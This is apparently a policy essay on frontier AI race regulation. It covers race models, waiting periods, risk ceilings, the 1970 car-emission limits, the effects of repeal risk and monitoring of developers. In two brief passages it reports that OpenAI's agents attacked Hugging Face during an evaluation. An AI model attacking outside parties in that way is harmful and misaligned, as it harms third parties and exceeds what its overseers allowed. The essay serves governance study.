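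One plausible explanation is that a subsidy puts the other developers under more pressure. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were losing a simulated race were more likely to choose the unsafe option, which offered a way to catch up. They also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. If companies behave similarly, helping a slightly more careful developer could lead its rivals to take more risks, which its slightly greater care wouldn't offset. The experiment can't show how strong this effect would be in a real company, but it gives a government reason to doubt that subsidized compute for the more careful of two similar developers will make their race safer.

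### When strict rules cost more than they save

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) finds that safety rules help only in some kinds of race. In its model, a player who takes precautions pays a small cost each round and advances at speed 1. A player who skips them advances at a higher speed, s, but has a probability p of suffering a disaster and losing everything. The first to finish wins a large prize, and players who finish together share it. The paper simulates 100 players who tend to copy whichever strategy earns more.

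In a short race, the final prize matters much more than the income from each round. Two careless players finish s times as fast as two careful ones, but each keeps its winnings only with probability 1 − p. Their average earnings per round are therefore s(1 − p) times those of careful players. The players are better off as a group if they all take precautions when s(1 − p) is less than 1, which means

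p > 1 − 1/s.

A careless player who meets a careful one finishes first and takes the whole prize, so there is an extra temptation to be careless. Precautions spread through the population only if

p > 1 − 1/(3s).

If skipping precautions makes a player 1.5 times as fast, these limits are 0.33 and 0.78. When the probability of disaster is between them, players would all be better off if everyone took precautions, but they end up skipping them, so regulation helps. Above 0.78, fear of disaster makes players take precautions without a rule. Below 0.33, a rule reduces their average payoff because they lose more by slowing down than they gain by avoiding disasters.

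The length of the race changes the result. In the paper's example, the prize is worth 10,000 and each round brings in 4. Over 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 per round and far outweighs that income. Over a million rounds, it is worth only 0.01 per round, and the steady income matters more. Careful strategies then usually win without regulation, and under some conditions the players would earn more on average if somebody encouraged them to take risks.

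These averages cover only the players. Han and colleagues get similar results when a disaster also harms the other competitors, but a catastrophe caused by AI could harm billions of people who had no chance of winning the prize. A company may reasonably take a 30% chance of losing an investment, but it should not take a 30% chance of a catastrophe on everyone else's behalf. The model therefore gives reason to be wary of strict rules for risks that fall mainly on the developer, but it is weak support for leaving frontier developers unregulated.

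A strict rule can also move the race to an earlier stage. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) models two firms whose products get better and safer with time. The first to release takes more than half of the market, so competition makes both release too early. Suppose both would release after 12 months, but a regulator makes each firm wait three months between declaring its model finished and releasing it. The firms still compete for the same release date, so they declare their models finished after nine months. Customers still get the models in month 12, but the models have had three months less development.

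In Qi's example formula, quality rises quickly at first and then levels off. If a firm removes its model's remaining faults at a rate of 10% a month, the model reaches 70% of its maximum quality after 12 months but only 59% after nine. A waiting period of a year or more would be worse still, because the firms would submit their models immediately, with almost no development.

This result depends on firms freezing their models during the review. If they could fix faults found in the review, they would do some of the lost safety work while they waited. The paper's model also treats quality and safety as the same thing, whereas further development can make a frontier model both more useful and more dangerous. The paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed. Its warning is still relevant to any rule that starts a waiting period when a developer declares a model finished, including the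 proposed nine-month minimum age for models used in research.

Qi finds that a minimum quality standard works better than a fixed wait, because a firm gains nothing by submitting a model before it is good enough. The regulator can still set the standard so high that the losses from delay exceed the harm it prevents. The regulator also has to define the standard precisely. Qi warns that a vague one may work much like a waiting period, and points to the repeated delays in writing technical standards for the EU's AI Act.

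### A risk ceiling that developers may be unable to meet

A regulator could also promise a level of safety that no developer can reach in the time available. In Gan's example, the combined hazard of three developers may not exceed 4.9% a month, or about 1.6% each. Developers also may not reach any level of capability more than 12 months later than they would at full speed, because a foreign rival might otherwise overtake them.

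Gan calculates the least time that developers would need to meet the ceiling:

1. If nobody had done any safety research, simply running the final model would create a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. A hazard is a rate, so it can be greater than 1. At 2.82, the chance of getting through a whole month without a catastrophe would be about 6%.
2. Safety research has to divide that hazard by 57, which takes about 5.8 halvings.
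3. At the usual safety share of 5%, a month of research removes 8.3% of all later hazard. Using all compute for safety means 20 times as much compute, but Gan assumes diminishing returns, so developers learn only 2.74 times as fast. Each halving then takes 2.9 months.
4. The 5.8 halvings therefore take about 17 months.
5. The takeoff period lasts 18 months at full speed, and the second limit allows 12 more, so developers have 30 months.

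At the assumed productivity, 17 months fits within 30. Less productive research would take longer, and the two limits can't both be met if productivity is below 57% of the assumed value (17.2/30). The table applies Gan's formulas to other values.

| Productivity of safety research, relative to Gan's assumption | Months of full safety effort needed | Lowest hazard ceiling that 30 months could allow |
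|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 0.24% a month |
| 0.69 | 25 | 2.1% |
| 0.57 | 30 | about 5% |
| 0.5 | 34 | 8.2% |
| 0.25 | 69 | 48% |

If productivity might be only half of what Gan assumes, the regulator would have to raise the ceiling to at least 8.2% or allow more than 16 months of delay. Even this might not be enough, because the table assumes that developers spend all 30 months on safety research. In practice they also have to build the models, and each stronger model adds some danger.

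Gan therefore looks for a plan that would fully work. Developers spend the first 12 months entirely on safety research. Their compute quadruples in that time, so they can then follow the original development path with 12.5% of their compute instead of 50%, and put the other 87.5% into safety. This plan stays within both limits if productivity is at least 0.69 of the assumed value. At 0.69, the probability of catastrophe is 8%. For productivity between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan's analysis doesn't establish whether any plan would work.

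Under the plan, customers would receive no AI services from these developers for 30 months. Over five years, they would lose 13% of the value they would otherwise have received. If the regulator could be sure that productivity was no lower than assumed, a milder plan would meet both limits and customers would lose only 4.1%. Better evidence about safety research would therefore reduce customers' losses under a strict ceiling and make the ceiling more credible.

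The ceiling is less strict than it sounds, for two reasons. Developers going at full speed wouldn't exceed 4.9% until month 13, so a company that ignored the future could carry on as usual for a year, even though Gan finds that an extra month of safety research is worth most at the start. The ceiling also limits each month's risk but not the total. Developers who stayed exactly at 4.9% for 30 months would create a 77% probability of catastrophe. The plan above does much better because its hazard is far below the ceiling for most of the period. A regulator could address both problems by requiring a minimum safety share from the beginning and capping the total risk.

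### Why nobody knows how productive safety research is

The productivity of safety research is hard to measure because no AI catastrophe has happened, so researchers can't observe whether a new method makes catastrophes less frequent. They can test whether it makes a current model deceive people less often, for example, but they can't easily use that result to estimate the hazard from a much stronger future model.

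Gan derives the assumed value from the AI Futures Project's judgement that a government cap on risk would cut the probability of catastrophe to about 40%. Gan treats that policy as a 12-month pause and calculates how productive safety research would have to be for the pause to have the same effect. The figure of 0.57 is a fraction of this assumed value, so it rests on a guess, and a regulator can't directly check whether real research meets it.

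Gan cites Amodei's argument that current AI models have made safety research much more productive than it was a few years ago. This is a reason to expect improvement, but not an estimate of how much. Researchers also don't know how much of what they learn from today's models will apply to later ones. If half of that knowledge lost its value by the end of the takeoff period, the plan of learning first would need research to be more productive than Gan assumes.

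A mistake about productivity matters under a weaker rule too. Gan finds that if safety research were three quarters as productive as assumed and developers had to spend only 5% of their compute on it, they would put all the rest into capability research, and the probability of catastrophe would be 89%. A regulator who is unsure how productive safety research is should therefore test any proposed limit against a pessimistic estimate as well as the expected one.

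### The 1970 limits on car exhaust

Governments have sometimes set standards that industry couldn't yet meet, to make companies develop the necessary technology. This approach, called technology forcing, was the basis of the US Clean Air Act of 1970. According to MECA's *Regulatory Background on the U.S. Mobile Source Emission Control Program*, lawmakers knew the technology didn't exist. MECA is a trade association for makers of emission controls, so its members benefit from strict limits.

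The act required hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide emissions from new cars to fall 90% below those of 1970 cars by the 1975 model year. Nitrogen oxide emissions had to fall 90% below 1971 levels by the 1976 model year. *Milestones*, a timeline of American vehicle regulation, gives the limits as 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons, 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide and 0.4 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile.

Senator Cooper, who sat on the committee behind the bill, defended the fixed deadline in the Congressional Record of 1970. "If you don't fix these standards, you won't get the maximum effort," he said. Congress had some reason to think carmakers were holding back. Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s* recounts that an inventor named Houdry had built a rudimentary catalytic converter, which cleans exhaust gases, by the late 1950s. The government later accused carmakers of conspiring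 for years to keep such technology off the market, and the case ended in a settlement.

The car industry said in 1970 that it couldn't meet the deadline. The Environmental Protection Agency's *Decision of the Administrator* (1973) records that five manufacturers, including Ford, General Motors and Chrysler, applied to the agency to suspend the 1975 limits. Time reported that the agency's head, William Ruckelshaus, gave them one more year but set interim limits. A second reprieve followed, and by 1975 the deadlines had moved to 1977 for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide and to 1978 for nitrogen oxides, according to the Congressional Record. *Pollution and oil shortage*, an undated teaching text, says that the limits were finally postponed to the 1980 model year because of the fuel crisis and technical difficulties.

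Carmakers missed the original deadline but still cut emissions substantially. According to the same 1975 account in the Congressional Record, they put catalytic converters in their 1975 models to meet the interim limits, which took them 83% of the way to the final goal. If that means 83% of the required 90% cut, emissions had fallen by about three quarters in five years. In the Live Science article, law professor Ann Carlson writes that today's cars are 99% cleaner than those of 1970, though later rules and inventions contributed to that.

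This history is good evidence that a standard stricter than existing technology can meet can speed up the development of better technology. It doesn't show that Congress chose the best level, because no comparable American car industry faced a milder law, and some improvement would probably have come anyway. According to the Congressional Record, one speaker in the Senate argued in 1973 that carmakers had too little time to design cleaner engines, so they were adding devices to clean up the exhaust of dirty ones. AI developers on a tight deadline might similarly add filters and monitoring to a model instead of finding a safer way to train it.

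The comparison with AI is weaker in other respects. A laboratory can measure a car's exhaust in grams per mile, whereas assessors have to judge the risk from an AI model. Congress could also point to an early version of the solution, but nobody has an early version of a method that reliably makes very powerful AI safe. When a carmaker missed the deadline, the extra years of dirty air were harmful, but regulators could try again. If a government postponed a limit on AI risk just as developers approached the most dangerous models, it might not get a second chance.

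A compute rule could most usefully copy the interim limits of the 1970s, when carmakers who won a postponement still had to cut emissions at once. An AI law could likewise set a demanding safety standard and cap capability research until developers meet it. Developers who missed the deadline would have to keep their research slow, which would give them a strong commercial reason to solve the safety problem. The cap would have to start early, because a delay imposed late can raise the risk.

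## Keep the rule in force and its changes foreseeable

A developer that expects a strict rule in three years has a reason to start preparing now only if it also expects the rule to last. The easiest work to put off is the work that takes longest to pay for itself, which includes much of what would make a limit on AI workable, such as safer training methods and records of compute use that an auditor can check. Researchers have measured how companies respond to doubts about climate policy, but no comparable study covers frontier AI developers. Conclusions about them therefore rest on experience in other fields, a short legal history and formal models.

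### Why governments go back on strict rules

Suppose a government announces that in three years it will limit capability research to 5% of each developer's compute. The announcement does some good straight away, because developers who believe it begin to prepare. Once the limit starts, that benefit is in the past, and the government will be tempted to relax the rule even if nothing unexpected has happened. If the developers are ready, letting them go a little faster would bring more economic growth. If they aren't, enforcing the limit would halt work at important companies and might help a foreign rival. Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent. Developers can foresee the temptation, so they prepare less, which makes it more likely that they won't be ready.

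Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, describe three ways in which a regulator's plan for a risky technology can come apart:

- The company knows that the regulator can change its mind, so it behaves in a way that will get it a better rule later.
- The regulator learns more over time. A rule that guarded against many possibilities looks excessive once the regulator has excluded some of them.
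- The company scales up the technology, which nobody can undo, and the regulator no longer gains anything by carrying out its original plan.

The first of these should worry an AI regulator most, because there are so few frontier developers. If none of them prepares for the rule, the government must either relax it or stop all frontier development. If even one prepares, the others can hardly claim that the rule is impossible to meet. Companies that want a postponement therefore do best if they all stay unprepared, and only a handful of them need to hold back for that to happen. The carmakers' postponement of 1973 shows that a regulator may give way when several companies say they aren't ready. A government could discourage developers from staying unprepared by promising that any developer that complied on time could keep working while the others waited. Each unprepared developer would then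 lose heavily if a rival complied.

### What a chance of repeal does to safety spending

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a safety system costs a developer 100 and saves it 30 a year for five years, perhaps by making audits cheaper. The savings last only while the rule stands. If the rule is certain to last all five years, the system saves 150 and is worth buying.

Now suppose there is a 5% chance each year that the government repeals the rule. The first year's saving arrives with probability 0.95, the second year's with probability 0.95², and so on. Without discounting, the expected saving is

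30 × (0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + 0.95⁴ + 0.95⁵) ≈ 129.

If the yearly chance of repeal is 30%, the expected saving is about 58, so the developer would lose 42 on average by buying the system. Buying it stops being worthwhile when the yearly chance of repeal reaches about 13%.

Doubt about whether the rule will last also affects which kind of safety work a developer chooses. Suppose the developer could instead buy a filter that costs 23, saves 30 and lasts one year. It pays for each filter before it knows whether the rule will stay in force that year, and stops buying them once the rule ends.

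| Yearly chance of repeal | Chance that the rule lasts five years | Expected saving from the five-year system | Expected gain or loss on the system | Expected gain from yearly filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 150 | +50 | +35 |
| 5% | 77% | 129 | +29 | +25 |
| 15% | 44% | 95 | −5 | +9 |
| 30% | 17% | 58 | −42 | Not worth buying |

The rule is equally strict in every row. At 5% the developer prefers the lasting system, at 15% it buys only the filter, and at 30% it buys neither.

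A developer may do better to wait even when buying at once would be profitable. Suppose the rule is sure to last one year and then has a 60% chance of surviving an election and staying in force for the other four. If the developer buys the system now, it expects to save 30 + 0.6 × 120 = 102, for a gain of 2. If it waits and buys only if the rule survives, it has a 60% chance of gaining 20, or 12 on average. So it waits, and its models go without the system for a year.

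These calculations leave out penalties and any benefit the system would bring without a rule, both of which would favour buying. They also leave out the developer's other spending choices, such as more chips and better algorithms, which help it win the race whether or not the rule survives. A chance of repeal lowers the return on safety work that is worthwhile only because of the rule, but hardly affects the return on speed. A rule that developers don't trust to last could therefore shift their budgets towards racing.

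### Evidence from climate policy

Strictness and predictability are hard to tell apart because governments often argue most about a policy just as they tighten it. *Measuring and Assessing the Effects of Climate Policy Uncertainty*, an OECD working paper by Berestycki, Carattini and colleagues (2022), measures them separately. Its uncertainty index counts newspaper articles in 12 countries from 1990 to 2018 that combine words for the environment, policy and uncertainty. It measures strictness with an existing OECD index of environmental policies. Yearly changes in the two have a correlation of only 0.04, so a country can tighten its policy without making it less certain, or the reverse.

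The paper then compares investment by about 430,000 firms in mining, manufacturing, utilities and construction. Within each country and year, it tests whether firms in industries with high carbon emissions react more to a change in uncertainty than firms in cleaner industries. This removes the effect of anything that hits the whole economy at once, such as a recession. A 10% rise in uncertainty cuts an exposed firm's investment by about 2 to 3% in the same year, but the effect is gone two years later. The effect is strongest in polluting industries and among firms that depend on expensive equipment. Stricter policy slightly raised investment in the most demanding versions of the test, though the statistical evidence for that is weak.

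*Climate Policy Uncertainty and Firms' and Investors' Behavior* (Basaglia, Berestycki and colleagues, 2025) finds a similar pattern over three decades in the United States. Uncertainty about climate policy lowers capital spending, employment and research in polluting industries, and firms then file fewer patents, especially for clean technology. This effect is separate from that of changes in the policy itself. *Environmental policy stringency and technological innovation* (Johnstone, 2012) combines patent counts with a survey of business executives in 77 countries between 2001 and 2007, and finds that countries with stricter environmental policy produced more environmental inventions. Together, these studies suggest that a government can be strict without discouraging investment, but that it loses some investment if companies can't tell what it will do next.

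A government's record on one policy may also affect how far companies trust it on another. *The Effect of Regulatory Uncertainty on Investment* (Fabrizio, 2013) studies American states that required electricity suppliers to obtain some of their power from renewable sources. Some of these states had repealed an unrelated reform of their electricity markets. After the requirement, average yearly investment in new renewable capacity rose from 45 to 108 megawatts per state in the states with a repeal, and from 28 to 204 in the others. This gap is consistent with investors losing trust after a repeal, but the averages alone don't prove that lost trust caused it, because the states with a repeal supplied only 26 yearly observations after the requirement, and states also differ in wind, sunshine and demand.

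Unclear rules can slow companies down as much as unstable ones. *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation* (Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen, 2026) cites a study of American medical devices in which the first company to seek approval for a new type of device waited about a third longer than those that followed. The delay shrank when the regulator published objective guidance. In a race, such a delay would reduce the advantage of arriving first, but unintentionally, and no company could plan for it.

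Stability is harmful if the rule is bad. A report from SIEPS, the Swedish Institute for European Policy Studies, finds that European countries with good institutions grow faster when those institutions are flexible, and that the worst results come from institutions that are poor but stable. The report is about economic growth and whole systems of government, so it is only loosely relevant to a single safety rule, but it is still a reason to make changes foreseeable instead of trying to prevent them.

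### How far the comparison holds for AI

Most companies in the climate studies are small, and the median firm in Berestycki and colleagues' sample has 12 employees. Firms that size have to take policy as given, but a frontier developer can speak to ministers directly, and its decision whether to prepare for a rule can change what the government does. Statistics on small firms don't capture this influence, so they probably understate how much a developer could gain by not preparing.

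AI companies also replace their products much faster. A power plant has to earn back its cost over decades, but a developer may replace a frontier model within months. It can therefore recover the cost of a safeguard built for one model before the next election. Foreseeable rules matter less for that kind of safeguard than for data centres, monitoring systems and long safety research programmes, which all outlast several models.

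The climate effect fades within two years, which a power company can tolerate. In Gan's scenario, takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed, so safety work that a developer put off for a year or two would come after the most dangerous models.

The evidence gives little support for welcoming uncertainty as a way to slow AI down, even though uncertainty discourages investment. The patents that firms gave up were mainly for clean technology, and the nearest equivalent in AI is safety work. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen also note that large firms cope better with unpredictable rules than small ones, so uncertainty might weaken the smaller developers while the leaders keep racing.

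### How AI rules have changed so far

AI regulation has all three sources of policy uncertainty that *The Macroeconomic Effects of Climate Policy Uncertainty* (Gavriilidis, Kanzig and colleagues, 2026) identifies: debate about proposed rules, political or legal challenges to existing ones, and rules too complex to be clear.

A political challenge can end a rule even when it requires little of companies and they broadly accept it. Under the US executive order of October 2023, the Commerce Department proposed that companies building the most advanced systems should report their safety tests and their measures against theft. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, estimate that this would have meant about five companies each sending one email every few months. None of those companies objected to the basic idea. Some conservatives objected that the government was relying on the Defense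 Production Act, a law about supplies for national defence, and officials abandoned the proposal after President Trump revoked the order in 2025. The proposal was vulnerable because it rested on an executive order, which a new president can revoke alone.

The state laws have a firmer basis, since repealing them takes a vote. But President Trump's December 2025 order against such laws set up a litigation task force and threatened to withhold broadband money from states whose laws it considers burdensome. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen argue that the order may itself hold back innovation by making the rules less certain. A developer covered by California's law has to comply now without knowing whether the law will survive. That uncertainty matters little for a cheap requirement like a transparency report, but it would matter a great deal for a limit on research compute.

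Even a statute may not last long. Berestycki and colleagues report that Australia passed an emissions trading law in 2011 and was dismantling it by 2013, and that Ontario moved to repeal its scheme in 2018. A company that had bought five years' worth of equipment to comply with the Australian law would have lost most of the benefit.

Part of the difficulty in Europe is that a developer can know the exact threshold and still not know whether it has to comply. Winter and Bullock write that the AI Act lets officials update many of its details, but that its focus on models is written into the statute. When a company modifies an existing model, it is often unclear whether the result is a new model, with all the duties that brings, or only a new version of the old one.

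California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, shows how quickly a fixed threshold can become obsolete. The bill would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model and reported spending less than $6 million on the final training run of the model it was built on. That figure leaves out earlier experiments, so the full cost was closer to the threshold, but the legislature would still have needed a new bill to change the number. An earlier draft had left the definition to a regulator, which would have been more flexible but less predictable. Winter and Bullock think lawmakers added the cost threshold to reassure startups that the law would never reach them.

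### When advance notice does harm

If developers know when a limit will start, they can rush to get ahead of it. Suppose a law announced in January will cap each company's monthly compute for capability research, from July onward, at the amount it used in June. A company that normally uses 40 units could use 80 in June and keep the larger allowance for as long as the law lasts. Its rivals would have the same incentive, so the law would speed up the race before the cap began. The regulator can prevent this by basing the allowance on a period before anyone knew about the law.

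Exempting existing models creates a similar incentive, because a developer gains by finishing its next model before the start date, even if that means less testing. The rule should therefore cover models already in use. The same behaviour can also occur under a rule already in force, as in Qi's example of a waiting period, where firms declare their models finished early.

Short notice would give developers less time to rush before a compute limit takes effect, but also less time to prepare. The regulator can reduce this conflict by giving more notice of monitoring requirements than of the limit itself. Developers need months to build monitoring systems and train auditors, so the regulator should publish those requirements early. They need no preparation to keep research compute at its existing level, so a law could require that from the day of the announcement, then tighten the limit on a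 published schedule.

A known end date causes problems when the pause ends. In Gan's scenario, compute quadruples during a 12-month pause, and a developer that returns to its old research share then works twice as fast as it would have before the pause. A pause at the start therefore delays the end of the takeoff period by only 5.2 months. Developers also have a strong incentive to spend the last weeks of the pause preparing to restart before their rivals. A regulator could preserve the full 12-month delay by letting research resume at one eighth of compute, the share in Gan's plan of learning first.

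An approaching end date can also weaken restraint while the rule is still in force. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms keep to a slow pace partly because cheating would provoke their rivals into racing. If everyone expects a race after 31 December anyway, that threat no longer deters cheating in November, and compliance depends entirely on inspections and penalties. A better limit would continue by default until developers met a published safety condition. Some would rush to meet it, but this would speed up safety work, provided that assessors could tell real progress from a good presentation.

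### Change the limit by a published method

A regulator that promises never to change a rule will probably break the promise, because nobody knows how dangerous the models of 2028 will be. It can more easily promise to change the rule in a particular way. ITIF's *When Does Environmental Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation?* (2018) advises regulators to set goals over the long term, when conditions favour innovation, and to be "patient but vigilant" while companies look for ways to reach them. For a compute rule, the law could fix the method for setting the compute threshold and let the threshold change.

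The simplest method is a formula. A law could set its compute threshold each January at one tenth of the training compute of the largest model released by then. If that model took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25. If the largest model a year later took 2 × 10^27, the threshold would rise to 2 × 10^26. Developers could forecast the threshold from public information, and no official could move it to help or hurt a particular company. The formula would also keep the threshold close to the frontier, where a rule about racing needs it to be. The formula's inputs have to be hard to manipulate, which is difficult with so few developers. For example, a limit based on the industry's average spending on safety would give every company a reason to spend less.

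Formulas also go wrong as technology changes, so someone has to review them. If reviews happen on fixed dates and changes take effect only after a fixed delay, developers know when the rules could change. California's yearly advice on its definitions follows part of this pattern. But frontier training compute doubles every six months, so runs grow fourfold between yearly reviews. The formula therefore has to account for ordinary growth, so that reviews are needed only to correct its mistakes.

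How predictable a rule is also depends on which quantity it regulates. Investors could predict when a product would arrive more easily under minimum shares of compute than under a risk ceiling, because in Gan's work the delay under a ceiling depends on how productive safety research turns out to be.

### A speed limit that responds to evidence

Koh and Sanguanmoo offer the most developed theory of a limit that changes. In their model, a company scales up a technology in steps it can't reverse. The technology is either good or dangerous, and nobody knows which. Scaling it up and the passage of time both reveal something about it. The company may learn more than the regulator. It is also willing to take more risk than society is, because it gains disproportionately if the technology is good or escapes part of the harm if it is dangerous.

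Their adaptive speed limit works as follows:

1. At each date, the regulator asks how far it would scale up the technology if it controlled the company itself. It uses only the information it has, and it counts the benefit of waiting for more.
2. It makes that level the company's cap.
3. The company can go up to the cap without paying anything and may not go above it.
4. At the next date, the regulator repeats the exercise with whatever it has learned. The cap can stay where it is or rise.

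The paper's first theorem is that no other rule guarantees society a better worst-case outcome, whatever the company privately knows and however much it likes risk. Those other rules include taxes and payments that depend on the company's whole history. A simplified example with invented numbers helps explain why the theorem holds.

Suppose society gains 10 from the next step if the technology is good and loses 10 if it is dangerous, while the company gains 10 or loses only 2. Society would want the step if the chance that the technology is good is above 50%, but the company would take it at any chance above 1/6, or about 17%. If the company stops short of the cap, it must have seen evidence that puts the chance below 17%. Society would want it to stop then too, so the regulator can leave it free below the cap. If the company thinks the chance is 30%, it will go up to the cap although society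 would rather it didn't. The regulator can't see the company's estimate, but the cap limits the harm.

The second theorem shows that, among rules with this guarantee, the adaptive speed limit is the only one the regulator would never later want to replace, provided the technology has a finite number of levels. A rule whose charges fell as the company approached the cap, for example, would push the company upwards even when it had private reasons to stop, and the regulator would later want to remove that push. The speed limit creates no such push and is what the regulator would choose afresh at every date, so it doesn't rely on anyone keeping a promise made years before.

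The result also holds if the technology becomes safer over time, for example because safety researchers find remedies, and if harms are harder to fix at a larger scale. The regulator then sets a lower initial cap, because waiting brings better protection as well as information.

The theory includes only one company, which is a serious gap when applying it to a race. With rivals, a company that stopped below the cap might lose the prize, so it would continue despite evidence that would otherwise have stopped it. The freedom below the cap would then be less useful, and a regulator would probably want a lower cap. A real law would also need to let the regulator withdraw an AI model that turns out to be dangerous, but the theory leaves this out because it assumes the technology can't be scaled back.

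Time-consistency also prevents second thoughts only if the regulator's aims stay the same. A new government that cared more about growth, or one that developers had persuaded, could still raise the cap or abolish it. A statute, a published method and a regulator with some independence from ministers offer more protection against such reversals than time-consistency does.

Developers would also know less about the future cap than they would under a fixed schedule. A company might build a safety system for a tight limit, then see the limit loosened after good news. It would lose as much as in the repeal example, but because of evidence about the technology, which it can follow and partly predict. Publishing which tests move the cap, and how far each result moves it, would keep most of that predictability.

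### The case for waiting

Winter and Bullock argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation in the short term while spending freely on the ability to regulate later. They assume that AI could transform society within ten years, that nobody can tell what its risks will be, that some government oversight is inevitable, and that building a competent regulator takes years. They would begin with reporting duties, protection for whistleblowers, audits and government testing of models, which cost developers little.

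They argue that governments have a poor record of anticipating technology. In 1992, the United States passed a law on home audio taping that the personal computer soon made largely obsolete. Rules also tend to stay in place, so a bad early choice is hard to correct. Koh and Sanguanmoo similarly think the 2023 public letter calling for a pause on large AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and developers had learned a great deal by building them. Both works appeared before July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

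Gan calculates how much developers gain by delaying a pause, starting from a point when the takeoff period is already under way. Suppose they spend 12 months on safety research instead of capability research. If that research triples in productivity as models improve and half of what researchers learn early on becomes obsolete, the best time to start is about month 9. The probability of catastrophe then falls by 48 percentage points, compared with 45 if the pause starts at once. If productivity stays constant, waiting gains almost nothing. Waiting therefore helps only slightly even in favourable circumstances, and the earlier results show that a late pause can raise the risk if safety research achieves nothing.

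The argument for waiting also leaves out much of the commitment problem. A government that keeps all its options open gives developers nothing to prepare for. It will probably act in a hurry after an accident, with rules no one could foresee. Companies that expect this may rush to build as much as they can beforehand.

Winter and Bullock mention if-then rules, which take effect only when a stated condition is met. Such a rule would meet much of this objection. A legislature could pass a cap on capability research now and leave it dormant until, for example, government testers found that a model could carry out most AI research without human help. Developers would know the limit and what would trigger it, and those who doubt that such a model is near would expect it not to constrain them for years. The government would have to run or supervise the tests, so that a developer couldn't delay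 the cap by not testing its models.

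## Monitor the developers

A cap that starts when a model passes a test, or a rule that reserves 70% of compute for customers, works only if someone outside the company can find out what its models do and how it uses its chips. Other industries have long experience of inspection, but there is much less evidence about monitoring AI developers. It consists of a few months of outside evaluators working inside companies, engineering assessments of devices that mostly don't exist yet, and a formal model of how rivals respond to news about each other.

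### Four ways to inspect an industry

The first three rows of the table describe American practice.

| Regime | What inspectors measure | Who inspects | How often | Power to stop operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft certification | Whether the design, the factory and each aircraft meet safety standards | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which leaves many checks to manufacturers' staff | Before a new type enters service and after major changes; maintenance checks continue while it flies | Can refuse a certificate or ground every aircraft of a type |
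| Nuclear power plants | Safety equipment, operating procedures and radiation | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Inspectors work at each plant permanently; specialists visit | Can suspend a licence or order a shutdown |
| Bank supervision | Capital, cash, the quality of loans and risk controls | Federal and state examiners | Quarterly financial reports; examinations every 12 to 18 months; permanent teams at the largest banks | Can forbid a practice or close a failing bank |
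| Nuclear arms inspection | Amounts and locations of nuclear material, against what a state has declared | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Varies with the type and amount of material; cameras and seals cover the time between visits | None; its board can refer a state to the UN Security Council |
| Frontier AI at the end of 2026 | Training compute, safety tests and serious incidents | Mostly the developer, plus evaluators it invites | With each new model, and within days of an incident | None for evaluators; the European Commission can require a developer to withdraw a model |

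Aircraft certification is the hardest of these to copy, because it approves a finished design against a settled standard. It also shows the risk of depending on a company's own experts. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, investigators criticised the FAA for leaving so much of the certification to Boeing. An AI regulator would face the same risk from the start, since most people who understand frontier models work for the developers.

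Nuclear plants and the largest banks have inspectors on site all the time, which is the closest precedent for evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic itself made the comparison with banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. But inspectors also have to act on what they find. Federal Reserve supervisors found weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank well before it collapsed in March 2023, but didn't make the bank fix them in time.

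Arms inspectors mainly check that the material a state declares matches what they find, and they use environmental samples and satellite images to look for undeclared material. A regulator could account for compute in the same way. Suppose a developer owns 100,000 chips, which provide 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Under the minimum shares that the AI Futures Project suggests, at least 50.4 million would go to customers and 18 million to published safety research, leaving at most 3.6 million for capability research. If inspectors can't trace 5% of the total, the developer could be doing twice as much capability research as the law allows. Compute accounts therefore have to be accurate to within about 1% of the total, which is hard for a company that moves work between chips all day.

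### One in a billion and one in a hundred

The AI Futures Project compares its example risk ceiling of 1% a month for each company with the FAA's limit on catastrophic failures. The FAA allows each type of catastrophic failure at most one chance in a billion per flight-hour. A month has about 730 hours, so the project's ceiling is roughly one chance in 73,000 per hour, or 14,000 times the FAA's limit.

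A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would average one catastrophic failure of a given type about every 330 years. A company at the AI risk threshold would average one catastrophe about every eight years, and the victims could include everyone. The project calls this threshold "enormously high". It set the threshold at 1% by guessing how far the United States could reduce the risk alone while staying ahead of China, then dividing the remaining risk among three companies.

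Neither figure can come from experience alone. If a company's true risk were 1% a month, it would have a 5% chance of getting through 25 years without a catastrophe. It would therefore take about 25 years without a catastrophe to show with 95% confidence that the risk was below 1% a month, but the AI Futures Project's example assumes a full-speed takeoff of only 18 months.

Aircraft engineers can't fly a new design for a billion hours, so they calculate its risk from the failure rates of its parts. If two independent systems each fail about once in 30,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 900 million hours. The calculation works because engineers have measured how often the parts fail and can keep the systems separate. Nobody has comparable failure rates for an AI company's safeguards, and a capable model might get around several of them by the same method. An assessor's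 estimate of 1% therefore relies much more on judgement than the FAA's number does.

### What makes AI harder to inspect

A nuclear bomb requires nuclear material, so counting the material comes close to measuring the danger. Compute is only a proxy for the danger of an AI model, so a regulator with perfect records of compute would still have to test the models.

Inspectors also can't tell from the chips alone what a developer is using them for. In a single day, the developer can use the same chips to answer customers, test a safeguard and train a more capable model. Inspectors have to look at the work itself, and even then an experiment may serve both safety and capability.

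Inspection has to cover training and internal use, because AI models can do harm while their developer is still testing them. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, and a regulator that waited for a release would have missed that attack. Aircraft can be inspected later, just before the first commercial flight, because they endanger passengers only once those passengers are on board.

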